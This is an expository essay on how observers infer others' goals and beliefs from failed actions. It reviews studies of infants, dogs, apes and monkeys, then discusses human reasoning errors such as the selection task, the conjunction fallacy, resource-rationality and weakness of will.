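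Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their program's answers with the actual goals of five people who produced 30 paths each. After three quarters of a path, the program ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the word game. These results are encouraging, but five people are very few, and the test covered only goals. To test beliefs, researchers could tell half of a group that the noodle shop was closed, let everyone go to lunch, and see whether the model or a human judge could identify from their routes who had known.

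## Do infants and animals draw these distinctions when they watch others fail?

Most of the observers in those studies were adults, who can say what they think an agent wanted or believed. Infants and animals can't, so researchers have to infer this from their actions, such as asking for help, waiting for food or fetching a toy. Infants seem able to tell a faulty toy from an incompetent person, and several species react differently to people who won't give them food and people who can't. It is much less certain whether any of them can tell a false belief from ignorance.

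A lack of reaction is hard to interpret, because an infant may understand a failure and still do nothing about it. In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had an adult stretch for objects he couldn't reach. In three of the four tasks, 18-month-olds handed him the object more than 60% of the time, but in the fourth they hardly ever passed him his cap. Bridgers and Gweon (2018), in *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping*, suggest that the children may not have been sure they were allowed to pick up the cap.

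### The person or the toy?

If someone presses a button on a toy and nothing happens, the toy may be broken or the person may be using it wrongly. Gweon and Schulz (2011), in *16-Month-Olds Rationally Infer Causes of Failed Actions*, tested 83 infants on this problem. In one experiment, infants watched four attempts to make a green toy play a sound, two of which worked. Some infants saw one adult succeed twice and another fail twice. Others saw two adults who each succeeded once and failed once, or a single adult who succeeded twice and failed twice. The infants then tried the toy themselves and got no sound.

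Infants who had seen one adult always succeed with a green toy and another always fail were more likely to hand the toy to a parent. The other infants were more likely to reach for a red toy, which was within reach throughout, according to MIT News. Every infant had seen the green toy work half the time, so they must have noticed who had succeeded with it.

Four attempts can be good evidence of whether failures come from a faulty toy or from differences in people's skill. Suppose a faulty toy works half the time for everyone. A sound toy works 95% of the time for the half of the population who have the knack, and 5% of the time for everyone else. One adult succeeding twice and another failing twice is about three times as likely with a sound toy as with a faulty one. Each adult succeeding once and failing once is about 28 times as likely with a faulty toy as with a sound one.

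The infants may just have noticed that some people could work the toy, which would make it worth giving to a parent even if they didn't blame themselves for its silence.

Slightly older children can also tell a broken toy from a user who doesn't know how it works. Bridgers and Gweon describe an experiment in which two- and three-year-olds learned that a yellow button played music and a red one did nothing, except on one toy where neither button worked. An adult who hadn't seen this pressed a button, got no music and asked for help. If she had pressed yellow, the children fetched her another toy. If she had pressed red, they turned her toy over and showed her the yellow button. (She may have thought that red was right or simply picked a button, so the children didn't have to tell false belief from ignorance.)

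Bastos, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Do dogs rationally infer the causes of failed actions?*, adapted the infant experiment for pet dogs. Two people took turns trying to open two gates, and then each stood at one gate while the dog's owner called from the far side. In the first experiment, one person opened both gates and the other opened neither, so a dog that understood why the attempts failed should have gone to the competent person. In the second, both people opened the same gate and failed at the other, so such a dog should have gone to the gate that worked. Twenty dogs took part in each experiment, with two trials per dog.

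The dogs showed no preference in either experiment. The researchers measured the strength of this result with a *Bayes factor*, a likelihood ratio for all the data together. In the main analysis, the dogs' choices were more probable if they were choosing at random than if they had a preference, by a factor of about 3.5 in the first experiment and about five in the second. These ratios are moderate evidence that the dogs chose at random. In another analysis of the second experiment, the ratio was close to 1, which is hardly any evidence either way.

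Every dog tried to reach its owner, so lack of motivation doesn't explain the result. But the dogs had to remember what each of two people had done at each of two gates, and their owner's call may have distracted them. Dogs also don't usually open gates themselves, whereas the infants had handled the toy. Bastos and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the dogs were unable to work out the cause or the task was too demanding. It would have helped to test whether the dogs remembered who had opened which gate.

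### People who won't and people who can't

In 2004, Josep Call and colleagues fed 12 chimpanzees through a hole in a clear panel and occasionally withheld the food. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, the experimenter showed unwillingness by staring at the food, eating it himself or teasing the chimpanzee with it. The researchers paired each of these behaviours with two kinds of inability that looked similar. Teasing, for instance, resembled clumsily dropping the food on the way to the hole.

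The chimpanzees begged and protested more when the experimenter teased them than when an obstacle stopped him from passing the food, but they didn't beg significantly more than when he was clumsy. They left sooner when he teased them than when he was clumsy, but not significantly sooner than when there was an obstacle. From about nine months, human infants also react more impatiently to an unwilling adult than to a clumsy one.

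In *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021) tested 51 dogs using a partition that the dogs could walk around. An experimenter withdrew a treat on purpose, dropped it by accident, or tried to push it through a blocked gap, and the treat always ended up on her side. The researchers expected dogs to hesitate if she had meant to keep the treat. On average, 43% of a dog's total waiting time came when she withdrew the treat, 32% when she dropped it and 25% when the gap was blocked.

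Dogs may have learned, however, that they can eat food that people drop. Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023) note in *Unwilling or unable?* that the experimenter in the earlier study also said "ha-ha" when teasing, "oops" when clumsy and "oh" when blocked. In their own study, the experimenter kept silent with a neutral face, and the dogs couldn't get round the barrier. They tested 48 dogs and then another 48, and both groups spent more time away from the experimenter, and more time sitting or lying down, when she teased them than when she dropped the food.

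This is good evidence that dogs notice a difference between teasing and clumsiness. It is weaker evidence that they understand intentions, because the first group stayed away longest when the hole was blocked. If the dogs cared only about whether the experimenter was willing, they should have treated her much the same when she was blocked as when she was clumsy. They might well have given up on the closed hole because they cared about their chances of being fed. However, the dogs sat and lay down more with the teaser than in either of the other conditions, which does fit a response to willingness.

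The second group met a different person in each role and could then choose between the two. The dogs went to the clumsy one first 47% of the time and chose the bowl she was pointing at 46% of the time. Neither figure differs significantly from chance. If the dogs had concluded that one person was generous and the other wasn't, it didn't affect these choices. Völter and colleagues point out that both experimenters had fed the dogs between the tests, which may have cancelled out any preference.

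Studies that use only a blocked hole are harder to interpret. In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, Canteloup and Meunier (2017) tested 15 Tonkean macaques with a human who teased them with a raisin at an open hole (unwilling), offered it at a closed one (unable), or waved a pebble while the raisin lay on the table (distracted). The monkeys spent 35% of the time grasping at the item when the human was unwilling, 14% when she was unable and 6% when she was distracted. But only the unwilling human held food at an open hole, so a monkey that knew nothing about her intentions would also have grasped most in that condition.

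The original paper had further evidence that the monkeys understood her. They seemed to threaten her more when she was unwilling, and to show more signs of frustration (yawning and scratching themselves) when she was unable. Canteloup and Meunier withdrew both comparisons in a 2019 *Correction* because of statistical errors. Only four of the 15 monkeys had made any threats. The correction did not change the grasping result or the finding that the monkeys begged more from an unable human than from an unwilling one, but a blocked hole could explain both.

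Webb Phillips and colleagues (2009) found that six capuchin monkeys distinguished unwillingness from inability when a person handled the food, but not in a control where rods moved it in the same way. The movement of the food alone therefore can't explain their reactions. They may still have learned from experience which human gestures lead to being fed.

### Helping someone who is wrong

In 2009, David Buttelmann, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello tested how infants help someone who is looking in the wrong place. A man put a toy in one box, and an assistant moved it to another. The man then tried to open the first box, which was now empty. If he had been out of the room during the move, most 18-month-olds fetched him the toy from the other box. If he had watched the move, they more often helped him open the empty one. They seemed to work out what he wanted from what he believed.

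Buttelmann and colleagues gave the same test to 34 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, half in each condition. The apes chose the box holding the object on 76.5% of trials when the man had missed the move and on 53.1% when he had seen it.

This doesn't show that the apes understood false belief. They might have followed the rule that anyone who doesn't know where his object is must be looking for it. A man who missed the move doesn't know where the object is, so an ape following this rule would fetch it without considering where he thinks it is.

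The second study therefore included an *ignorance control*, in which the man had no belief about where the object was. He handed it to the assistant and left while she was still holding it. She put it in one box and then moved it to the other. When he came back and tugged at the empty box, the 15 apes in this condition chose the box with the object on 50.1% of trials. The 14 apes in a new false-belief condition did so on 72.0%. The rule about ignorance predicts the same choice in both conditions, so this result counts against it.

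The true-belief result fits poorly with the researchers' explanation. If a man knows that his object is in the other box but still pulls at the empty one, he probably wants the empty one open. Apes that understood his belief should have chosen the empty box well over half the time, but they chose it 47% of the time. Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that it is hard to see why anyone would want an empty box open, and 16-month-old infants had also chosen at random in this condition. That may be right, but a simpler rule explains the apes' choices without this assumption.

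| | He missed the move | He saw the move | He never knew where it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box with the object, as chosen by apes | 76.5% and 72.0% | 53.1% | 50.1% |
| Prediction if apes understand his belief | Object | Empty box | Either |
| Prediction if they assume that ignorant people are searching | Object | Either | Object |
| Prediction if they assume he wants his object when he pulls at the place where he last saw it | Object | Either | Either |

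The last rule fits every column. It still requires an ape to remember what the man saw, but not to understand that he is wrong. The assistant's furtive manner may also have affected the results by drawing the apes' attention to the object and its new box. She moved the object furtively in both false-belief conditions, and the researchers describe nothing like this in the other conditions.

Another experiment with apes has a similar problem. Christopher Krupenye and colleagues (2016) showed them films in which a person dressed as a gorilla hits a man and hides in a haystack. The gorilla then leaves while the man is away. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, reports that about a quarter of the roughly 40 apes looked at neither hiding place when the man came back. Most of the other 29 looked first at the haystack where he would wrongly expect to find the gorilla.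 They weren't looking there because they could see the gorilla or knew it was there, since it had gone. But as Bugnyar points out, they might have learned that people look for things where they last saw them.

### Can other laboratories repeat the infant results?

Krupenye and colleagues adapted their method from a 2007 study of two-year-olds by Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra. In that study, the toddlers looked towards the place where a mistaken person was about to search. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* reports that children did not do this when researchers, including Southgate and Csibra, repeated the study.

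The children also failed to look ahead when they didn't need to think about anyone's belief, so the method wasn't measuring what it was meant to measure. The researchers therefore conclude that the 2007 result should no longer count as evidence that toddlers understand belief, but not that toddlers lack this understanding.

Other methods have had mixed results. In 2018, Cristina Crivello and Diane Poulin-Dubois repeated the helping test with 18-month-olds and did not get the original result. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* reports a more encouraging study, in which infants watched rabbits open boxes after a toy had moved from one box to another. When the rabbits knew about the move, infants spent 58.2% of their looking time on the rabbit that opened the new box. When the rabbits wrongly thought the toy was still in the old box, infants spent 57.0% on the one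 that opened the old box. Each condition had about two dozen infants, and both confidence intervals began only just above 50%.

The ManyBabies consortium, a network of infant laboratories, designed a much larger joint test of a simpler question. It planned to recruit around 500 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and see whether they look ahead differently depending on whether a character has seen an object move. The researchers left false belief for later work, which is sensible because a method that can't separate knowledge from ignorance is unlikely to detect an understanding of false belief. But a toddler could pass this test without understanding that people can be wrong.

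### Knowledge without belief

Apes and monkeys may be in the same position as such a toddler. In 2008, Juliane Kaminski, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello had chimpanzees compete for food hidden under cups. A chimpanzee chose after its competitor and couldn't see what the competitor had taken, so it did best by working out which food the competitor knew about. The chimpanzees took account of whether the competitor had seen the food being hidden, but not of whether it had a false belief about where the food was. Six-year-old children took account of both.

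Rhesus monkeys showed a similar pattern in experiments by Drew Marticorena, Laurie Santos and colleagues (2011). When a person had seen where some fruit went, the monkeys looked longer if she reached for the wrong box, as if this surprised them. When she had a false belief about where the fruit was, they looked equally long whichever box she chose.

In *Knowledge before belief* (2021), Jonathan Phillips and colleagues argue that the ability to recognise what others know is more basic than the ability to recognise what they believe, and generally develops first. People usually assume that recognising knowledge requires understanding belief and then checking that the belief is true and well founded. But children talk about what people know before they talk about what people think, and adults judge what someone knows faster than what she believes. On this view, an ape can predict that someone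 who saw the food will find it, even if the ape can't represent a mistaken belief about where it is.

The two more recent ape studies count against this claim, but not decisively, since a rule about where someone last saw an object could explain both. The tests also differed in that chimpanzees in Kaminski's game were trying to get food for themselves, which may have distracted them, whereas Buttelmann and colleagues gave a reward whichever box the apes chose.

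Daniel Horschler, Laurie Santos and Evan MacLean (2019) questioned whether monkeys even represent ignorance. A person watched fruit go into one of two boxes, and a screen then blocked her view. In one condition, the fruit came out of its box and went straight back in. In the other, the box opened and closed but the fruit stayed inside. When the fruit had stayed inside, the monkeys looked longer if she reached for the wrong box. When it had moved, they had no clear expectation, although it was back where she had last seen it.

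She was right about the fruit's location in both conditions, so monkeys that tracked her beliefs should have expected her to find it in both. Horschler and colleagues suggest that monkeys keep track of a link between a person and an object she has seen. If the object moves when she isn't looking, the link breaks and the monkeys make no prediction. On this account, they only have to stop thinking of her as knowing where the fruit is, which doesn't require thinking of her as ignorant.

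In 2025, Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye reported that bonobos point to a hidden treat sooner and more often when their partner hasn't seen where it went. A person sat opposite a bonobo while someone else hid the treat under one of three cups. Sometimes a barrier stopped the person from seeing which cup it was. Either way, he then asked where the treat was and waited.

This goes further than the monkey results because the bonobos acted on the person's lack of knowledge, whereas the monkeys only stopped making predictions. But the bonobos may have pointed whenever the link between the person and the treat was missing. Only three bonobos took part, and they had unusually close contact with humans. One, Kanzi, was famous for learning to communicate with symbols. The study shows that some bonobos can respond helpfully to ignorance, but it gives little evidence of how common this is.

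### Rules about behaviour

Povinelli's objection to tests of what animals understand about unobservable things applies here too. He and Derek Penn argued in 2007 that if an animal sees a man facing a box when food goes in, it can predict that he will go to that box, without concluding that he *knows* where the food is.

Cecilia Heyes offers an even simpler explanation for many of the results, that they come from general processes such as attention and memory. She calls this *submentalizing*. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon found that 15-month-olds looked longer when a woman searched for a toy where it really was, although she hadn't seen it move there. Heyes suggested that the infants may have looked longer only because the arrangement of shapes and movements was newer to them.

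Krupenye and colleagues tested this kind of explanation in 2017 by replacing the man in their films with a moving shape. The apes no longer looked ahead to where the man would have gone. So general effects of movement and memory probably don't explain the apes' earlier success, though a learned rule about people still could.

The philosopher Marta Halina answers the more general objection in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* (2015), arguing that it is a version of the *theoretician's dilemma*, an old puzzle about science. A theory about electrons connects some observations with others, so a sceptic can always propose keeping the connections and leaving out the electrons. Scientists can have evidence for electrons without solving this puzzle, and Halina argues that psychologists can likewise have evidence that animals understand minds.

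Halina is right about this, but her argument doesn't rule out any particular rule, so researchers still have to test the plausible ones. One plausible rule is that people look for things where they last saw them, and the main ape experiments haven't ruled it out.

One test is to give a person a belief that didn't come from seeing. In a 2008 study by Hyun-joo Song and colleagues, a ball was moved while a woman was away, and someone then told her where it was. The 18-month-olds expected her to look in the new place, but not if the other person had only mentioned liking the cup it was in. The infants evidently took account of what the woman had heard as well as what she had seen. However, the study measured how long they looked, as several of the disputed experiments do.

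Another test relies on the observer's own experience. In 1998, Heyes proposed letting an animal try two kinds of goggles, only one of which it could see through, and then showing it others wearing them. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2019) applied this idea using a barrier that looked solid from a distance. Some apes had learned up close that they could see through it, while others had tried one that really was solid. All the apes then watched the same film, in which an object moved while a man was behind the barrier. Only those that had tried the solid barrier expected him to look for it in its old place.

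The man behaved identically for both groups, so no rule about his behaviour alone could explain the difference. The apes had to use what they had learned about their own view to work out his. Even Povinelli once recommended tests like this. The result is the best evidence so far that apes understand what others can't see, but it is less clear that they understood that the man's resulting belief was false. Bastos and colleagues note that dogs have apparently failed tests of this kind.

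### When "doesn't know" becomes "will get it wrong"

Someone who doesn't know which of two boxes holds a toy will pick the right one first half the time, but young children often seem to expect her to fail. Ted Ruffman (1996) showed children and a doll a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. Without the doll seeing, he moved a green bead from the round dish to a bag. The doll was told only that the bead came from the round dish, so it couldn't know whether the bead was red or green. When Ruffman asked what colour the doll thought it was, children tended to say red, which was wrong.

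A child may pass the standard false-belief test with Maxi's chocolate without understanding false belief. The child may reason that Maxi didn't see the chocolate move, so he doesn't know where it is, so he will look in the wrong place. With only two cupboards, the wrong place is also where Maxi believes the chocolate is. Adding a third, empty cupboard would help separate the two explanations. A child who understands what Maxi believes will always choose the cupboard where he left the chocolate, while one who expects him only to be wrong should choose it about half the time. If children choose that cupboard in four independent tests, the likelihood ratio in favour of understanding false belief is 16.

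William Fabricius and colleagues reported in 2010 that many five-year-olds who pass false-belief tests fail similar ones in which the character's belief is true. The researchers think these children predict success only when someone can see the object or has just seen it, and otherwise predict error. If so, passing the standard test at four or five doesn't show that a child understands belief.

Nese Oktay-Gür and Hannes Rakoczy (2017) have a different explanation. If Maxi knows where his chocolate is, asking where he will look is an odd question, and a child who has begun to understand belief may suspect a trick. When the researchers made the question less odd, children's difficulty with true beliefs largely disappeared. Friedman and Petrashek had also found evidence against the rule in *Children do not follow the rule "ignorance means getting it wrong"* (2009). The rule may therefore describe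 how children answer certain questions better than what they think ignorant people will do.

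## When does error show that an agent is irrational?

A woman misses the 14.10 train, which leaves from a station 25 minutes' walk away. If she read an old timetable that put the train at 14.30, she reasoned well from a false premise, which is not a failure of rationality. If she read the right timetable but worked out that she could leave home at 13.50, she was irrational because she reasoned badly from true premises. If she knew she had to leave by 13.45 but stayed to finish a television programme, she was irrational because she acted against her own judgement.

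An agent who reasons from a false belief is rational only if she had decent grounds for that belief. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich (1985) describes an experiment in which Lee Ross and colleagues asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told some people that they were doing very well, some that they were average and others that they were doing badly. Afterwards they admitted that the scores were invented, and showed each person the sheet that had assigned her score. Those who had been told they were doing very well still rated their ability higher than those who had been told they were average. Their high opinion of their ability was reasonable at first, but not after they learned that the scores were invented. An observer therefore needs to know what evidence someone had for a false belief before excusing it.

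### Four cards and a rule

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the selection task in 1966. In one version, half of each card is masked:

- card A has a circle on the left, and its right half is masked,
- card B has no circle on the left, and its right half is masked,
- card C has a circle on the right, and its left half is masked,
- card D has no circle on the right, and its left half is masked.

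Which masks must you remove to find out whether, on these cards, a circle on the left means there is a circle on the right?

The answer is A and D, because only a card with a circle on the left and none on the right would break the rule. C can't break it, whatever is under the mask. According to Stich, only 5 of 128 university students (4%) got this right. Most of the others chose A and C, or A alone.

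People did far better when the cards were envelopes and the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp. In one experiment, 22 out of 24 people correctly chose the sealed envelope and the one with the wrong stamp. Richard Griggs and James Cox later found no improvement among American students, who had never lived with such a postal rule. But Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak showed in 1985 that American students did well if they were given a reason for the rule. So people can do well with an unfamiliar rule if they can see what it is for.

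The stamp rule also changes the question, from whether a rule is true to whether someone has broken it. People may do well with the envelopes because they are good at catching rule-breakers, even if they have no general grasp of "if". Their success therefore doesn't show that they could do the logic all along and that the abstract cards hid this ability.

### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked which is more probable, that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

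Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Rating the combination as more probable is the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways to prevent it.

| Version | People | Preferred the feminist bank teller |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Rate how likely each statement is | 119 | 82% |
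| Rate them, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to the first | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate them, after several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge how well Linda matches a type, and she looks more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller.

Asking for numbers of people instead of percentages can reduce the error much more. In another of their problems, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% of students made the error. This fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

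It is less clear that asking for frequencies removes the conjunction effect in the Linda problem. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig thought it would, and Kahneman disagreed, so they ran a joint experiment with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects*, report that asking for frequencies was not enough by itself. The effect disappeared with some wordings once they removed the irrelevant statements that usually accompany the two that matter. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the study with 1,032 people. A catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, lists the outcome as mixed because the effect appeared for Linda but not for a second character, James.

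### Cohen's defence of human reason

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, a paper from 1981, argued that no experiment of this kind could show people to be incompetent reasoners. As Stich sets it out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The only evidence for a norm of reasoning is people's intuitions about which particular inferences are good. A theorist looks for the simplest principles that fit most of these intuitions, and puts up with a few exceptions.
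2. A psychologist who wants to describe people's competence also looks for the simplest principles that fit most of the same intuitions.
3. The two theories therefore have the same content, and people's competence can't fall short of the norm.
4. Mistakes in experiments must come from performance, for instance from lapses of memory or attention.

Cohen accepts that people often reason badly, but he denies that this could reveal a defect in their underlying reasoning competence, much as a slip of the tongue doesn't reveal a defect in someone's grammar.

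*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the paper in 1981 with replies from Kahneman, Tversky, Wason, Stich and many others. Stich's later paper uses the comparison with grammar against Cohen. French and Korean speakers have different linguistic competences, so people may also have different competences in reasoning. Cohen's argument would then produce several norms. If each person's competence sets the norm for her, a foolish inference is correct for anyone who finds it natural. If the majority sets the norm, most people can't be wrong about probability, yet most do seem to overlook *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

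Stich prefers to take the norms of reasoning from experts, after they have reflected on their principles and cases. Experts can then find ordinary people's reasoning defective, just as physicists can find fault with ordinary people's physics. Cohen could fairly answer that experts are people too, and that they reached their norms by refining ordinary intuitions. But that answer shows only that some people can reason well after a lot of work.

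Even if norms come from people's own intuitions, people can fall short of them, because their intuitions about cases can conflict with principles they are not willing to give up. Tversky and Kahneman gave doctors descriptions of patients and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. On average, 91% of the doctors ranked a combination of a likely and an unlikely symptom above the unlikely one alone, although a combination can't be more probable than either of its parts. When the researchers discussed these errors with another group of 24 doctors, nobody defended their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. So the doctors had broken a rule that they themselves accepted.

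### Four ways to explain an error away

In 2000 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West listed four explanations of an error that don't require irrationality. The person may have had a momentary lapse. The task may have needed more memory or processing capacity than she had. The experimenter may have judged her answer by the wrong norm. Or she may have understood the question differently and answered her own version correctly.

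In 1981, Kahneman complained that defenders of human reason recognised only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". Stanovich and West looked at differences between people for evidence that could count against each excuse for subjects' errors.

Stanovich and West concluded that momentary slips explain little of the error on these tasks. If errors were slips, someone who erred on one task would be no more likely than anyone else to err on the next, but scores on several of the tasks had correlations of 0.25 to 0.40 with one another.

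**Limited computation.** If a task exceeds some people's capacity, those with more capacity should do better at it. The researchers used scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, as a measure of capacity. SAT scores correlated 0.39 with performance on the selection task and 0.47 with accuracy in judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion is unbelievable. They correlated 0.55 with a combined score on seven tasks, so they accounted for about 30% (0.55 squared) of the variance in that score. Some students with modest SAT scores still gave the standard answers, so capacity can't be the whole explanation.

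**The wrong norm.** Here they borrowed Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's idea that the more people understand a sound principle, the more willing they are to accept it. If a norm is right, more able people should follow it more often. Most of the tasks fitted this prediction, but two well-known probability problems did not.

Someone who hears "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist" can sensibly judge "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" more probable. Many psychologists consider this reading intelligent, because it assumes that the speaker had a reason for mentioning feminism. But of 150 students, the 121 who committed the conjunction fallacy had SAT scores averaging 82 points lower than the 29 who avoided it. The selection task gave a similar result.

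| Rule in the selection task | Correct | Average SAT if correct | Average SAT if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factual rule about travel | 17 of 214 | 1270 | 1187 |
| Beer drinkers must be over 21 | 143 of 215 | 1206 | 1170 |
| A manager must approve sales over $30 | 127 of 214 | 1198 | 1189 |

The gap between abler and less able people was large on questions whose meaning psychologists dispute and small on others. Stanovich and West suggest that people quickly and automatically infer what a speaker means, and that abler people more often override this with slower reasoning about the question as worded.

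### How good are these tests?

The published replies were divided. David Funder thought that differences between people undermined the charge of systematic irrationality, since some people evidently avoid the errors. Robert Sternberg objected that the ability in question was too narrow to support such general conclusions. Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, point out that rationality tests usually consist of unfamiliar problems, and that one kind of intelligence test measures how well people solve such problems. The correlations may therefore reflect the tests as much as the norms. They are also modest, at about 0.20 to 0.35 for tasks on probability and scientific reasoning, according to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*.

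The two problems that didn't fit are more damaging. In one of them, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Someone chosen at random tests positive. The probability that she has the disease is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

Students who answered above 90% had higher SAT scores than those who answered below 10%. Stanovich and West took this as a sign that the usual norm, Bayes' rule, might not apply. But the person in the question was chosen at random and nothing else is known about her, which is when Bayes' rule applies most clearly. It is much more likely that the abler students were wrong. (Some of the others may have got a low answer just by repeating the one in 1,000 given in the question.) If the abler students were wrong, abler people's preference for an answer is only weak evidence that it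 is right.

Asking people what they understood gives better evidence about whether they read the question differently. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, gave 18 students in Munich the Linda problem, then asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary participant who didn't know the word. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical. Of the 15 students who had committed the fallacy, 12 gave no mathematical explanation. These 12 may have been judging how plausible a story was, in which case they broke no rule of probability. But the students gave their explanations after answering, so they might have been describing what they had just done instead of what they took the question to mean.

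Two of Tversky and Kahneman's results are hard to explain by saying that people read the question differently. They asked 62 of the doctors whether they had taken a symptom to be the patient's only one or one of several, and 60 said one of several. They also offered students $25 if a chosen sequence turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. The choices included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green in front. Whenever the longer sequence turns up, so does the shorter, so the shorter is the better bet. Yet 65% chose the longer one, which has a share of greens more typical of the die. The experimenters hadn't used the word "probability", and the prize gave the students a reason to want the likelier sequence.

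Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed in 1994 that people in the selection task treat the rule as a hypothesis about the world and look for the most informative evidence. Suppose someone wants to know whether eating tripe makes people ill, when one person in 100 eats it and one in 20 is ill. If tripe always causes illness, a fifth of ill people have eaten it, against one in 100 if it has no effect, so it is worth asking an ill person what she ate. Asking a well person is nearly useless, because she almost certainly hasn't eaten tripe either way. On this reading, choosing A and C makes sense, though this reading, too, fails to explain some behaviour in the task.

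But the question about the circles was explicitly about four cards. Stich reports that the experimenters took the masks off A and D for people who had chosen only A, and both cards turned out to have circles on the left. Many of them agreed that D made the rule false but still insisted that they had needed to see only A.

### The best use of a limited mind

Stanovich and West treat limited computation as an excuse for error. A more ambitious proposal is that an ideal designer would choose some errors for a mind with limited time and memory. On this *resource-rational* view, the best way of thinking maximises the expected value of the result minus the value of the resources the thinking uses.

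Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2014 that very rough guesses can be optimal in this sense. Suppose someone faces a stream of different yes-or-no questions, and on each the evidence makes one answer 70% likely to be right. She can weigh all the evidence, which takes 30 seconds per question. Or she can imagine one possible outcome, which has a 70% chance of matching the likelier answer, and answer accordingly. She will then be right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the questions. If she imagines three outcomes and goes with the majority, this rises only to 61%.

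If imagining an outcome takes one second and answering takes two, she gets about 11.6 questions right per minute by imagining one outcome, 7.4 by imagining three and 1.3 by weighing them all. But when she imagines only one, she gives the less likely answer 30% of the time, and an observer who saw only her answers might well call her irrational.

A rule can be useful even when it is usually wrong. Stich describes rats that avoid any distinctive flavour they tasted before falling ill, including when radiation caused the illness. If eating poison is 100 times as bad for a rat as missing a safe meal, the rat does better to avoid the food whenever the chance of poison is above about 1%. Stich uses this example to argue against the idea that evolution guarantees rational thinking, since natural selection favours survival, not true belief. It also suggests that an observer who counts only false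 beliefs may misjudge a sensible policy.

A theorist who is free to assume any amount of time and effort for thinking can make almost any error count as optimal. If weighing the evidence took one second instead of 30, the rough guess in the example would be a mistake. So the theorist has to estimate the time and effort from evidence other than the error they are supposed to explain, and the theory should predict how errors change when thinking takes more or less of either.

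Falk Lieder and colleagues tested such a prediction in 2018. People who estimate a number tend to stay too close to their starting point. If they stop adjusting because more thought isn't worth the time, they should adjust less when the penalty for taking time is higher, and more when the penalty for errors is higher. The researchers varied the two penalties separately, and people adjusted as predicted. This supports the resource-rational account of that bias, but each of the other biases needs its own test. The account also doesn't easily explain the doctors' error, which they could have avoided by comparing two items on a short list.

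### Acting against one's own judgement

The woman who stayed to watch television knew when to leave and didn't, but she made no error of reasoning. Philosophers call such a failure weakness of will, or *akrasia*, and some have doubted that it happens.

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody willingly does what she believes to be worse when something better is open to her. When people say that pleasure overcame them, he thinks they misjudged its size, because nearby pleasures, like nearby objects, look bigger than distant ones, and people lack the skill to measure them. Socrates therefore explains every apparent case of weakness of will as ignorance or false belief.

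Aristotle replied in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Socrates' view, that no one knowingly acts against what is best, plainly conflicts with how people seem to behave. He argued that someone can have knowledge without using it, like a person who is asleep or drunk. A drunk man can recite verses without taking them in. Similarly, someone may know that she shouldn't eat sweet things, but desire keeps her from applying that knowledge to the sweet in front of her. Aristotle admitted that this leaves Socrates partly right, since desire doesn't override knowledge that a person is fully using.

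Davidson offered a different account in 1970. He began with three claims that all seem true but can't easily be true together:

1. If someone judges that A would be better than B, she wants to do A more than B.
2. If she wants to do A more than B and thinks she is free to do either, she will do A if she intentionally does either.
3. People sometimes intentionally do B while judging that A would be better and thinking themselves free to do it.

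His solution was that "better" means something different in the third claim. The weak-willed person judges that A is better *in the light of all her reasons*, but doesn't go on to judge that A is better without qualification. Similarly, someone can judge that rain is likely given the barometer without judging that rain is likely. The weak-willed person therefore doesn't contradict herself, but she breaks a principle that a rational person follows, to act on the judgement supported by all the reasons she has. She has a reason for doing B, but no good reason for ignoring her stronger reasons for A.

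Weakness of will needn't involve pleasure or vice. In Davidson's example, a man in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He concludes that, everything considered, he should stay where he is, because one night won't matter and getting up will spoil his sleep, but he gets up and brushes them anyway.

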